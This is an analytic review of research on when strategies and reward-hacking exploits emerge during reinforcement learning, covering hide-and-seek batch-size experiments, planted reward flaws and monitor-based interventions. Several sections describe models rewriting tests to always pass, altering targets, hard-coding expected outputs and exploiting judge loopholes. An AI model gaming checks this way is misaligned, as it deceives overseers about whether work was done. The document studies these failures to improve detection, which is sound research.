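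Existing tests may also be poor at predicting problems that training creates. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares models' scores on seven safety benchmarks with the harmful behaviour the models developed during reinforcement learning. Most of the benchmarks failed to predict that behaviour. The best predictor measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinions. Its rank correlation with harmful behaviour was −0.87 in one environment, where models that scored as safer tended to develop less harmful behaviour. In another environment, the correlation was +0.31 and not statistically significant.

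Developers can weaken a test further by using it to steer training. *nostalgebraist's shortform* makes this criticism of the process Anthropic described for its Claude 4 models. If a developer runs the same evaluations on many checkpoints and adjusts training until most of them pass, the released model is bound to pass, and the result is weaker evidence that the underlying problem is gone. Stooke and colleagues reduced this risk in XLand by guiding training with one set of tasks and reporting results on a separate set.

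## Experiments on batch size, compute and environment design

Behavioural statistics and transfer tests can help date a new strategy, but they do not show why it emerged when it did. To investigate that, researchers can change one setting, train again and compare when the strategy emerges. Baker and colleagues did this with the batch size, the network design and the rules of hide-and-seek. For the batch size and network design, they measured how long training took to reach ramp defence, the fourth of the six strategies.

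### Batch size and the date of ramp defence

The default run used batches of 64,000 chunks, or 640,000 timesteps, and a model with 1.6 million parameters. It reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion frames, which took 34 hours. Larger batches shortened the time considerably because the agents needed fewer updates. The number of episodes needed hardly changed with batches of 32,000 chunks or more, but runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 chunks never reached ramp defence.

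These figures are less precise than they look. In their account of the six strategies, Baker and colleagues put ramp defence at about 110 million episodes, so the study's two dates for this stage differ by 22 million episodes, or about 20%. That is more than twice the interval between ramp use and ramp defence. Baker and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from chance variation between runs, rounding, or a different judgement about when the hiders had learned the defence. If a change of batch size moved the date by 10%, nobody could distinguish that effect from ordinary imprecision, especially as the number of runs with each batch size is not reported.

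### What the failed runs show

The runs with 16,000 and 8,000 chunks are censored, so they do not show that ramp defence was impossible with small batches. Baker and colleagues write that these runs "never converged" but do not give their length, so readers cannot tell the minimum time ramp defence would have taken.

Leaving censored runs out of an average makes a strategy seem to emerge earlier than it does. Suppose two runs reach a strategy after 130 and 150 million episodes, and a third stops at 200 million without reaching it. The two successful runs average 140 million, but the average over all three must be above 160 million. The median is safer because it is 150 million however long the third run would have taken.

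A single failed run is also limited evidence that a setting prevents a strategy from emerging. If a strategy had the same small chance of emerging in every episode and took M episodes on average, the probability of not seeing it in T episodes would be e^(−T/M). A failure after 400 million episodes would then have a probability below 5% only if M were less than about 133 million, which is close to the number of episodes the default run needed for ramp defence. Because learning accumulates, real emergence times probably vary less than this model implies, which would make a failure more informative. Researchers would still need several long runs at 16,000 chunks to show that the batch size prevented ramp defence.

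### The gradient noise scale

A theory of batch size from the year before the hide-and-seek study may explain part of this pattern. Each update follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters improves the training objective fastest. The algorithm can only estimate this direction from a batch, and a small batch gives a noisy estimate. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, defined a gradient noise scale that indicates how large a batch has to be before the noise stops mattering. Its simplest form is

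B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²,

where |G| is the length of the true gradient and tr(Σ) adds up, over all parameters, how much the gradient varies from one example to the next. With a batch of exactly this size, the expected squared error of the estimate equals the squared length of the true gradient. A batch ten times larger cuts the squared error to a tenth.

Below the noise scale, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress of each update. Far above it, doubling the batch adds almost nothing. McCandlish and colleagues derived from this a trade-off for a whole training run:

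(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1.

Here S and E are the numbers of updates and examples needed to reach a given level of performance, and Smin and Emin are their smallest possible values. The ratio Emin/Smin is the critical batch size, at which a run needs twice the minimum number of both updates and examples. In experiments on images, text and games, the noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. The critical batch size ranged from 20 for a small image model to more than 10 million for the full game of Dota 2, where the researchers could only set a lower limit.

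Because the number of examples E is the batch size B times the number of updates S, the trade-off can be rewritten as S = Smin(1 + Bcrit/B) and E = Emin(1 + B/Bcrit), where Bcrit is the critical batch size. Baker and colleagues did not measure the noise scale of hide-and-seek, so the table below assumes a critical batch size of 640,000 chunks for illustration.

| Batch size (chunks) | Updates, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum |
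|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 81 | 1.01 |
| 16,000 | 41 | 1.03 |
| 32,000 | 21 | 1.05 |
| 64,000 | 11 | 1.10 |
| 640,000 | 2 | 2.00 |

This explains the flat region well. Increasing the batch from 32,000 to 64,000 chunks nearly halves the number of updates but requires only about 5% more episodes. If the critical size were only 64,000 chunks, the same increase would require a third more episodes, which the researchers would probably have noticed.

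The formula alone does not explain the failures, because it contains no minimum batch size. At 8,000 chunks, it gives slightly fewer episodes than at 64,000 but about 7.4 times as many updates. If each update took as long as in the default run, ramp defence would take about 250 hours to emerge instead of 34. A limit on running time could therefore have ended the small-batch runs too early, although updates on smaller batches are usually quicker.

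Another possible cause is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The trade-off assumes that researchers tune the learning rate for each batch size, and smaller batches generally need smaller steps. Baker and colleagues, who used the Adam update rule, list a single rate, 0.0003, and do not mention adjusting it. McCandlish and colleagues found that the best rate for Adam at first grew as a power of the batch size, with an exponent between 0.5 and 1.

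If the exponent is 0.5 and 0.0003 was the best learning rate for 64,000 chunks, that rate would be 1.4 times the best one at 32,000 chunks, twice the best one at 16,000 and 2.8 times the best one at 8,000. In the theory, a step r times the ideal size makes r(2 − r) times as much progress as an ideal step. That gives 83% of the ideal progress at 32,000 chunks, none at 16,000 and negative progress at 8,000, which fits the observed pattern closely. The calculation is rough, though, because the expression for progress comes from an analysis of plain gradient descent rather than Adam, and an exponent of 1 would wrongly imply no progress at 32,000 chunks. McCandlish and colleagues also saw small batches depart from the trade-off curve in some Atari games, and suggested that other settings might matter more there. Training with 16,000 chunks at a lower learning rate, and for several times as many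 updates, would test the learning-rate explanation.

The theory may also fit some stages of hide-and-seek better than others. It describes how to make the most progress on the next update toward a fixed objective, but in self-play each new strategy changes what the other team has to learn. The critical batch size typically grew tenfold or more during training, so a batch large enough for learning to chase may be too small for learning to defend against ramps. The study doesn't report which strategies the failed runs had reached when they ended, which would be useful to know.

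### Batch size in OpenAI Five

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar comparison for OpenAI Five, measuring the training needed to reach a given TrueSkill rating. With a batch of 983,000 timesteps, the agent reached a rating of 175 in 2.5 times fewer updates than with a batch of 123,000. Because the larger batch was eight times the size, the agent needed about 3.2 times as much experience. The developers still considered the larger batch worthwhile because it let them train a superhuman agent in two months rather than an estimated five or more.

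The trade-off formula gives a critical batch size of only about 270,000 timesteps for a speed-up of 2.5, or 1.3 million observations if each of the team's five heroes counts separately. McCandlish and colleagues, however, measured a noise scale of at least 10 million for the same game. The agent reached a rating of 175 early in training, when the noise scale is lower, which probably explains part of the discrepancy. The final agent was rated above 250, and the benefit of large batches was already increasing between ratings of 100 and 175. The developers also kept the learning rate and other settings the same for every batch size, which may have disadvantaged the larger batches.

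Unlike the hide-and-seek comparison, this one includes an estimate of chance variation. Four runs with identical settings differed by about 2 rating points, on a scale where a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% chance of winning. The developers used this spread to estimate the uncertainty in each speed-up. However, the comparison relies on ratings, which do not show when a particular strategy emerged.

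The number of episodes needed also depends on how many times the system trains on each piece of experience. In OpenAI Five, using each piece two or three times instead of once roughly halved the speed of learning. In a run that used each piece about six times, the rating levelled off below 75. Two runs with the same batch size and number of games can therefore develop at very different speeds.

### What the critic can see

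In hide-and-seek, the critic that estimates future reward during training normally receives information about the whole arena, including objects and opponents hidden from the agent. Baker and colleagues trained another version in which the critic received only the agent's own observations. That run reached ramp use but not ramp defence. This result is also censored, but both versions had the same compute budget, so it shows that the full view made ramp defence emerge sooner.

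A critic with a partial view would probably make the advantages noisier. If its input doesn't show that a seeker is behind a wall with a ramp, it cannot distinguish a hider's loss caused by a bad action from one caused by a danger that already existed. That would raise the noise scale and the number of updates needed, though the study did not measure this.

The researchers also compared attention, which lets the network relate objects to each other, with simply pooling the information about all objects. The network with attention reached ramp defence in fewer episodes but took slightly more hours, because each update required more computation.

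### Randomised environments

Baker and colleagues also reduced the variety of their environment step by step, keeping the batch size constant, and counted how many of the six stages appeared.

| Players per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
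| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

Walls made the clearest difference. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when one hider faced one seeker and the boxes never varied. Without walls, no version got beyond four stages. Team size mattered only when there were no walls. In two of the versions that stopped at two stages, the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields.

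The researchers attribute these results to randomisation, which they think helps agents discover the very specific sequences of actions that tool use requires. But removing the walls also removes building material, since hiders can push a box against a wall to complete a shelter. In a simpler version of the game, the interior walls stayed fixed and only the doors and some starting positions changed. The agents still learned the first four strategies, with the hiders using two boxes to block the doors. This suggests that having walls mattered at least as much as varying them between episodes. Running the main game with one fixed layout would separate the two effects better.

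When training OpenAI Five, OpenAI used randomisation to make a rarely rewarded action easier to discover. The game contains Roshan, a powerful creature that early agents could not defeat, so they would have learned never to approach it. OpenAI randomised Roshan's health between zero and the full value, which gave the agents some easy fights to learn from. It also assigned heroes to random areas of the map to stop the whole team from staying together, but a later comparison showed little benefit from this.

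The order of changes can also matter. In the original run described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the developers introduced an item called Divine Rapier late, and it seemed harmless. In a second run that included the item from the start, the agents became weaker as they began to use it, but kept improving when the developers banned it. The developers suspect that the item, which other players can pick up when its owner dies, made the reward too variable for the critic to predict.

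The table also suggests that testing in a simplified environment can miss exploits. The flaw that lets seekers ride boxes was presumably present in the simulator with or without walls, but box surfing appeared only in the versions with walls. If the researchers had tested only the one-against-one game without walls, they would not have seen it.

### Small rule changes in the food games

The largest measured changes in emergence time came from variants of hide-and-seek with food. Baker and colleagues describe one in which hiders earn extra reward for eating while hidden from the seekers. Once eaten, the food reappears elsewhere in a central square, so the hiders do best by building a fort around the whole square.

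In another variant, the food protection game, seekers earn reward only by collecting food, and hiders lose the same amount. The hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and trap them there with boxes, rather than build a large fort around the food as the researchers had hoped. The researchers then varied a penalty for hiders that go too close to the outer walls.

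| Game | Rule | Billions of samples before the strategy emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Moving food | Square's side is 1/6 of the arena's | 15 |
| Moving food | Square's side is 1/5 of the arena's | 45 |
| Moving food | Square's side is 1/4 of the arena's | Did not emerge |
| Food protection | No penalty near the walls | 35 |
| Food protection | Penalty after the preparation phase | 70 |
| Food protection | Penalty throughout the episode | 140 |

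Increasing the side of the square from 1/6 to 1/5 makes its area 44% larger, but the strategy took three times as long to emerge. At 1/4, the hiders built only a small fort and ignored the food. A small fort already earned them the reward for hiding, so a large one presumably left them worse off until it was finished. That run is censored like the others, and the hiders might have abandoned the small fort in a longer one.

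The penalty changed when the strategy emerged by a factor of four. It discouraged hiders from approaching the corners where they would trap the seekers, so they had less reason to try the early steps of the strategy. The resulting strategies also differed slightly, so the dates are not for exactly the same behaviour. Without a penalty, one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers. With a penalty throughout the episode, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers away.

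The study does not give the number of runs for these variants either, but the threefold and fourfold differences are much larger than the 20% uncertainty in when ramp defence emerges. These differences suggest that an emergence time measured in one environment may not predict the time in another whose rules look almost the same. If the new strategy is an exploit, a small rule change could delay it well beyond the end of a test run without removing the flaw that makes it possible.

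### Hide-and-seek with pretrained agents

All these emergence times come from agents that began with random networks. *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, October 2026) revisited hide-and-seek with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model already trained on large amounts of other data. One hider prepares the arena, then one seeker takes over. The agents see only first-person images and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each agent reviews its attempts and writes lessons in a "playbook" that it reads in later rounds. The agents improve through these notes, without the policy updates of reinforcement learning.

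In the one run that Chi and colleagues describe, hiders built shelters by round 4 (at most 20 games) and seekers used a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (at most 50 games). In the original study, these strategies took about 25 million and 100 million episodes. Chi and colleagues call this a substantial gain in learning efficiency in their abstract, but they rightly warn in the main text that the figures do not give a direct ratio of sample efficiency. The original agents had to discover how boxes and ramps could be used, while GPT-6 Astra started with knowledge of tools and mainly had to learn how to handle them in this environment. Its training data may also have included descriptions of the original experiment.

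The dates also describe different events, since a seeker climbing a ramp in one game is close to a first occurrence, whereas the original dates mark whole stages of training. The run does not show how much the playbooks contributed, because there is no comparison with agents that played 50 games without them. The same method gave uneven results in a wheel loader task, where the scores in four successive rounds were 30, 0, 30 and 90.9, with one attempt per round.

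Emergence times measured in agents trained from scratch therefore do not apply to agents that already know the strategy in some form. The order of the strategies may apply more easily, since shelters came before ramps in both studies, but the environment may explain that order because a ramp is of little use until there is something to climb over. The effects of batch size are harder to apply to the pretrained agents, which did not learn from batches.

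Language models trained with reinforcement learning fall between these two cases. They start with extensive knowledge but learn through policy updates, as the original hide-and-seek agents did. In the Manufactoria experiment by Sun and colleagues, such a model still spent hundreds of steps with almost no success before a skill emerged abruptly. Pretraining may greatly shorten the wait for an exploit that resembles something in the training data, such as rewriting a test so that it always passes, but shorten it much less for one that depends on an unfamiliar quirk of a simulator. Chi and colleagues report no box surfing, but their run was far too short to provide much evidence that it wouldn't emerge in a longer one.

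## Experiments with deliberately flawed rewards

Nobody knew before the hide-and-seek runs that the simulator allowed box surfing, so the date given for its emergence depends on when people noticed it. Researchers can remove that uncertainty by building the flaw themselves. They choose a task whose true reward they can compute, train the agent on a proxy with a known flaw, and record both scores at every step. They can count the episodes that exploit the flaw and check any alarm against the step at which the count rose. They can also train a second agent on a reward without the flaw to see how it develops.

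### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations, which covered road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents with networks of different sizes on each flawed reward and then measured the true reward the agents earned.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell | Sharp transition |
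|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the junction | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
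| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped sharply at a particular network size. The motorway case described earlier, in which average speed replaces journey time, is one of the four.

Whether the true reward falls also depends on how the researchers define it. In the epidemic simulation, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward includes the political cost of restricting people before they can see many infections. In the diabetes simulation, the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks did worse on it because they used more insulin, but they also lowered the patient's health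 risk, and some patients would surely prefer that policy.

This can happen even when the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation across sample episodes in most of the cases they checked, including some in which the true reward fell. A designer who tested the proxy on a batch of ordinary episodes would have been reassured.

Like the motorway transition, the other three appeared between networks of different sizes, so they cannot be placed at a point within a run. Pan and colleagues examined the effect of training length in a separate Riverraid experiment. The agent was supposed to survive as long as possible while moving smoothly, but the proxy reward gave smoothness too little weight. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but with further training the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell. This seems to be the same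 flaw that did no harm when they varied the network size, so comparing sizes can miss a problem that appears with longer training. However, they do not describe a sudden change in how the agent played, so the experiment gives no evidence of a switch between strategies.

### A planted bias in a language-model judge

Wang and colleagues designed CHERRL, the environment for the bonus experiments described earlier, to supply dates within a run. One language model, the clean judge, scores each answer from 0 to 1, and a second judge checks only whether the answer contains the planted feature. The policy trains on

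proxy reward = clean score + α·b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. They planted four features (particular words, a reassuring tone, self-praise and a three-part layout) in two kinds of task, instruction following and health questions. This gave eight runs, each with one planted bias, all starting from the same model with 4 billion parameters.

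Their definition of onset requires two signals to pass their thresholds. One is the reward gap, the proxy reward minus the clean score, which equals α times the share of answers that earned the bonus. With α at 0.5, the gap thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of answers.

The other signal is the share of high-scoring answers that show the feature according to fixed text-matching rules. High-scoring answers have a proxy reward of at least 0.99, and a step needs at least 20 of them to count. This share can be much higher than the exploit rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain the feature and half of those have a clean score of at least 0.49, so the bonus lifts 50 of them into the high-scoring group. If a tenth of the other 900 answers reach 0.99 without the bonus, the group has 140 members and 36% of them show the feature. The reward gap would be only 0.05,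 too small for onset. Requiring both signals prevents a few chance exploits among the high-scoring answers from determining the onset date.

The twelve pairs of thresholds give twelve dates for each run. The reference onset is the most frequent date, or the earlier one if there is a tie. In all six runs with an exploit, the reference onset is the earliest of the twelve dates or one step later.

| Planted feature | Task | Reference onset | Odds ratio, first 60 steps |
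|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring tone | Health questions | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular phrases | Health questions | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part layout | Following instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

By these dates, at least about a sixth of all answers were already earning the bonus. The dates work well for their main purpose, grading an agent that searches training logs for exploits, but a monitor meant to catch an exploit when it appears in 1% of answers would need to be graded against earlier dates.

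A rule based only on the true reward would work poorly on some runs. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model was trained on a proxy reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward rose steadily from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. A rule that waited for the true reward to fall would never have triggered, and the proxy reward rose too steadily to show an obvious onset.

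A language model assigns CHERRL's clean score. Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 evaluation steps by hand and differed from the clean judge by 0.095 on average. Errors of that size do not affect the reward gap. However, the policy could also exploit a bias in the clean judge that nobody planted, and this would look like real improvement in the records. Outside benchmarks give some protection against this. The self-praise run on instruction following finished with 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a run without the bonus and 31.7 for the starting model.

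No exploit appeared in the two remaining runs, which paired instruction following with a reassuring tone and health answers with the three-part layout. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features are too rare in those tasks for the model to find them by chance before the runs ended. Both runs are censored, and checking this explanation would require longer ones.

### Does a link with success bring an exploit forward?

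Wang and colleagues propose that a model discovers a planted bias sooner if the feature tends to appear in answers that are good anyway. Training on the task itself would then make the feature more common before the bonus had much effect. They measure this link with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding the feature in successful answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) with the odds in unsuccessful ones.

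In an example with invented counts, the first 60 steps contain 400 successful answers, 12 of which have the feature, and 600 unsuccessful answers, 33 of which have it. The odds of the feature appearing are 12/388, or 0.031, among the successes and 33/567, or 0.058, among the failures. The odds ratio is 0.031/0.058, or about 0.53, which is the value for self-praise in instruction following. A ratio of 1 would mean no association between the feature and success.

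Across the six runs, a lower odds ratio generally goes with a later onset (rank correlation −0.83). If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would still occur about 6% of the time. The correlation also depends heavily on the two self-praise runs, which have the lowest ratios and the latest onsets. Among the other four runs, it is only −0.4.

Further runs with other bonus sizes weaken the case. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings and write that the relationship holds for every bonus, but their figures don't support this.

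| Bonus α | Phrases in health answers: odds ratio | Onset | Layout in instruction following: odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 133 | 0.88 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 91 | 0.86 | 301 |
| 1.0 | 0.87 | 70 | 0.95 | 262 |

With a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0, the layout had the higher odds ratio and still emerged nearly 200 steps later. Over the first 30 steps instead of 60, the layout had the higher ratio for all three bonuses. The ratio for the health phrases also varied by 0.12 between runs, more than twice the difference between the two features in the main experiment. These runs show at most that self-praise, which had a clearly negative link with success, emerged late.

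Rarity, which the odds ratio does not measure, could explain the late dates just as well. In the invented example, the feature appears in 45 of the 1,000 answers. If it appeared in 120 successes and 268 failures, the ratio would still be 0.53, but the model would receive the bonus 388 times instead of 45. The link with failure also seems too weak to cancel the bonus. With the original counts, 27% of answers with the feature succeed, compared with 41% of those without it. Even if each success were worth a full point, this difference would lower the average reward by 0.14 points, while the bonus would add 0.5. Reporting how often each feature appeared early in training would help to show whether rarity or the link with failure explains the late dates.

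### Why the three-part layout spread slowly

Exploits can also spread at very different speeds after onset. With the standard bonus, the prevalence of the favoured phrases in health answers rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. The three-part layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of producing the layout. They asked the starting model 300 times to produce each feature, and the second judge checked the results. The model succeeded in 100% of attempts with the words, 98.7% with the tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the layout. A policy that tries the layout and gets it wrong earns no bonus, so training reinforces the layout less often.

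That probably contributes, but a two-thirds success rate seems too high to explain such a large difference on its own. Only one of the four features was hard to produce, so anything else unusual about the layout would explain the data equally well. For example, many instruction-following prompts may already require a particular structure, which a three-part layout would break.

The layout spread equally fast under all three bonuses, reaching 20% prevalence at about step 170 and 30% at about step 311. Yet its reported onset moved from step 316 to step 262 as the bonus grew. The definition of onset may explain this shift if Wang and colleagues kept the same thresholds for these runs. A reward gap of 0.08 requires 27% of answers to earn a bonus of 0.3, but only 8% to earn a bonus of 1.0. The health phrases did spread faster with a larger bonus, reaching 20% prevalence at step 139 with the smallest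 bonus and step 80 with the largest.

### An exact true reward in Countdown-Code

The task in *Countdown-Code* needs no judge. The model must combine several numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the solution, and a second file with the test that checks the solution. It returns both files. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. An answer counts as an exploit when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

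This definition catches ways of cheating that nobody listed in advance. A 3-billion-parameter model, asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote the test so that it always passed. A monitor that checked only for edits to the test file would have missed every exploit by the smaller model.

Of eight models from the Qwen and Llama families, only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 answers written by OpenAI's o4-mini and trained them in the same way. Because the researchers had kept every answer that passed the returned test, about 1.2% of the answers (fewer than 200) were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being asked. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then reached exploit rates of 80–90% during training, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed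 near zero.

A control run shows that the cheating examples caused the exploitation, at least in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the researchers repeated the same reinforcement learning without them, the exploit rate stayed near zero throughout and the true reward rose to about 0.78. Few experiments on emergence times include such a direct comparison.

They also varied the share of cheating examples while keeping the fine-tuning set at 2,000 answers. In all three small models tested, exploitation began later with 5% than with 10% or 20%. The final exploitation rates followed no single pattern. Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% with every share, whereas Qwen2.5-3B levelled off near 19% with the smallest share and around 50% with the larger ones. Oddly, what appears to be the same Qwen model had reached about 60% with no examples at all. It may have learned to solve more of the problems from the honest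 answers in the fine-tuning set, leaving it less to gain from cheating. The curves appear to come from single runs, and they give no threshold for onset, so the order in which exploitation began across the shares is more reliable than any specific onset time.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task with 10% cheating demonstrations and added a model trained directly on the true reward to show how much honest skill the training could have produced. Training on the proxy alone quickly led to cheating. A method that also rewarded resemblance to the demonstrations came close to the model trained on the true reward and cheated very little.

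### Switching the flaw off and on again

Researchers who control the flaw can also remove it partway through a run. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a model that took 164 steps to reach a sustained exploit rate of 25%. At about step 180, with the rate near 40%, the researchers copied the model and trained the copy on the true reward for 80 steps, which cut the rate to 3%. When they restored the flawed reward, the rate returned to 25% after 22 steps.

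Some of this acceleration probably came from restarting at 3%, since the original run presumably began with far fewer exploits. Whatever the cause, an emergence time measured from a fresh model is a poor predictor of how quickly an exploit will return after developers suppress it, and they would have much less time to react to its return.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Agents can exploit a different flaw from the one researchers planted. In the Riverraid experiments, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. This planted flaw did no harm, because agents that survived longer also scored more points. But some agents found a simulator bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without firing. Researchers counting only the planted exploit would have missed these agents.

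Exploiting a planted flaw also tends to earn reward more reliably than exploiting a natural one. CHERRL's second judge gives the same bonus for nearly every appearance of its feature, while a real judge may accept a given trick on some questions and reject it on others. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied natural flaws in seven existing judges, some of which accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. Only 19 of the 174,760 answers sampled from the policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, matched any of the 14 known tricks, and the policy exploited none of them in three control runs of 300 steps.

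Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the behaviour instead of the flaw. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the tricks, each at a dose of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They then calculated each trick's exposure, which is the number of rewarded uses to expect per training step:

exposure = 256 × (share of answers with the trick) × (share of uses the judge accepts),

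since each step has 256 answers. A trick in 4% of answers that the judge accepts 63% of the time has an exposure of about 6.5. At 0.3%, the same trick has an exposure of about 0.5.

An exploit emerged in 12 of the 33 runs that started from these policies. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Higher exposure was also associated with earlier onset (rank correlation −0.84). All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, where GRPO gives a lone success a larger advantage. This supports rarity as an explanation for CHERRL's late onsets, because when the bonus is always given for a feature, runs differ mainly in how often the feature appears.

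The planted tricks made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning answers in these runs, so their frequency was far from natural. Lyu and colleagues also ran six tests with only two tricks, present in 3–3.8% of the answers, and the trick with the higher exposure again came first every time. In three of these runs, the other trick overtook it within 130 steps and had replaced it by step 300. The judge accepted this second trick more often, although its initial exposure had been lower than that of any trick that came first in the main runs. An environment with a single planted flaw cannot show one trick replacing another, so measuring when the first exploit emerges there does not indicate whether another will follow.

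## Repeated runs and forecasts of when an exploit takes over

Most of the emergence times described so far come from a single run per setting, and repeating a run with the same settings would usually give a different time. Training is random because the policy samples its answers and the training program shuffles the tasks, so an exploit that is rare at first may first appear at step 3 or step 60. The task where it appears also matters, since GRPO most strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard task. These chance differences have lasting effects because each rewarded exploit makes the next one more likely.

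Suppose ten runs with identical settings last 200 steps each. Eight reach dominance, at steps 80, 95, 110, 120, 140, 150, 175 and 190, and two don't. A researcher who did only one of these runs might report a date as early as step 80 or as late as step 190, or conclude that the exploit doesn't emerge. Across all ten runs, the median date is step 145, and a fifth of the runs reach dominance by step 95. These figures are more useful for deciding how long it is safe to train.

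### Ten runs per setting

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* repeats every experiment ten times. Its main environment has 992 programming problems and lets the model replace the "run_tests" function with its own version, a flaw that Deng and colleagues also use. An answer earns 3 points for passing whichever tests run and 0.5 for compiling. The prompt doesn't encourage cheating, but Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, learned to write tests that returned immediately or printed results without checking them.

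The starting model solved about 20% of the standard problems, and all ten runs on them ended in hacking. On an easier set of the same size, where the starting model solved 49%, only six of ten runs ended in hacking. A single run on the easier set would therefore have had a 40% chance of showing no takeover. The researchers had used three runs per setting in preliminary work and concluded that a single run would often have misled them.

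Even with ten runs, a gap as large as ten against six would arise by chance about 9% of the time if difficulty made no difference. Runs with monitors showed the same pattern, which makes the result more credible.

Hacking also emerged about 70 steps later on the easier problems. Part of that delay may come from the study's definition of hacking, which sets a higher threshold for a model that solves more problems. But if the average leaves out censored runs, which ended before hacking emerged, it understates the delay.

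Wong, Engels and Nanda extended the runs on the easier problems from 400 to 800 steps and found almost no change in the exploit rate. This suggests that some runs had settled into honest behaviour and were not just slow to find the exploit. However, the learning rate decays over each run, and if it had fallen to nearly zero by step 400, the extra steps could not have changed much.

When the researchers gave partial credit for each test passed, the first exploit appeared no later, but the time from the first exploit to takeover seemed to lengthen. Partial credit raised the average reward, so the early exploits had a smaller advantage. The overall delay was not statistically significant, but it is still useful to record both the first exploit and the takeover, because the takeover date alone doesn't show which stage changed.

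### What moved the date in 325 runs

Deng and colleagues did 325 runs with 33 training recipes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs took about 9,000 hours of computing on A100 GPUs. In 305 of them, the model could overwrite the tests and the prompt used the same wording as in the Qwen3-4B experiments above, so the two studies are not independent evidence about other kinds of exploit.

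The other 20 runs used a different flaw. The prompt included a few example tests and an instruction to write minimal code. Passing those examples was enough to earn the full reward, so the model could hard-code the expected outputs. An answer counts as an exploit here if it passes all the visible examples and none of the hidden tests. This rule avoids counting honest but faulty programs as exploits, but it misses some cheating. On a yes-or-no problem, a program that memorises the examples and answers "yes" to everything else might pass half the hidden tests, so it would not count.

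Deng and colleagues date each run by when it reaches dominance, which they call onset, and assign the final step to any run that never reaches it. This has no effect on the median if most runs reach dominance, but if most do not, the median is the length of the run. The test-overwriting runs with the larger model averaged only 193 steps, so this convention could easily affect their median.

Increasing the number of rollouts per task made exploits dominant earlier. The researchers attribute this to larger samples being more likely to contain a rare exploit, which training can then reinforce. Each step uses 16 tasks, so going from 16 to 64 rollouts per task raises the number of answers per step from 256 to 1,024. An exploit that occurs in one answer out of 10,000 would appear about every 10 steps instead of every 39.

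An exploit can take over at an earlier step but after more episodes. Dominance at step 160 with 16 rollouts would come after about 41,000 episodes, while dominance at step 80 with 64 rollouts would come after about 82,000. The same distinction between updates and experience came up in the hide-and-seek experiments on batch size.

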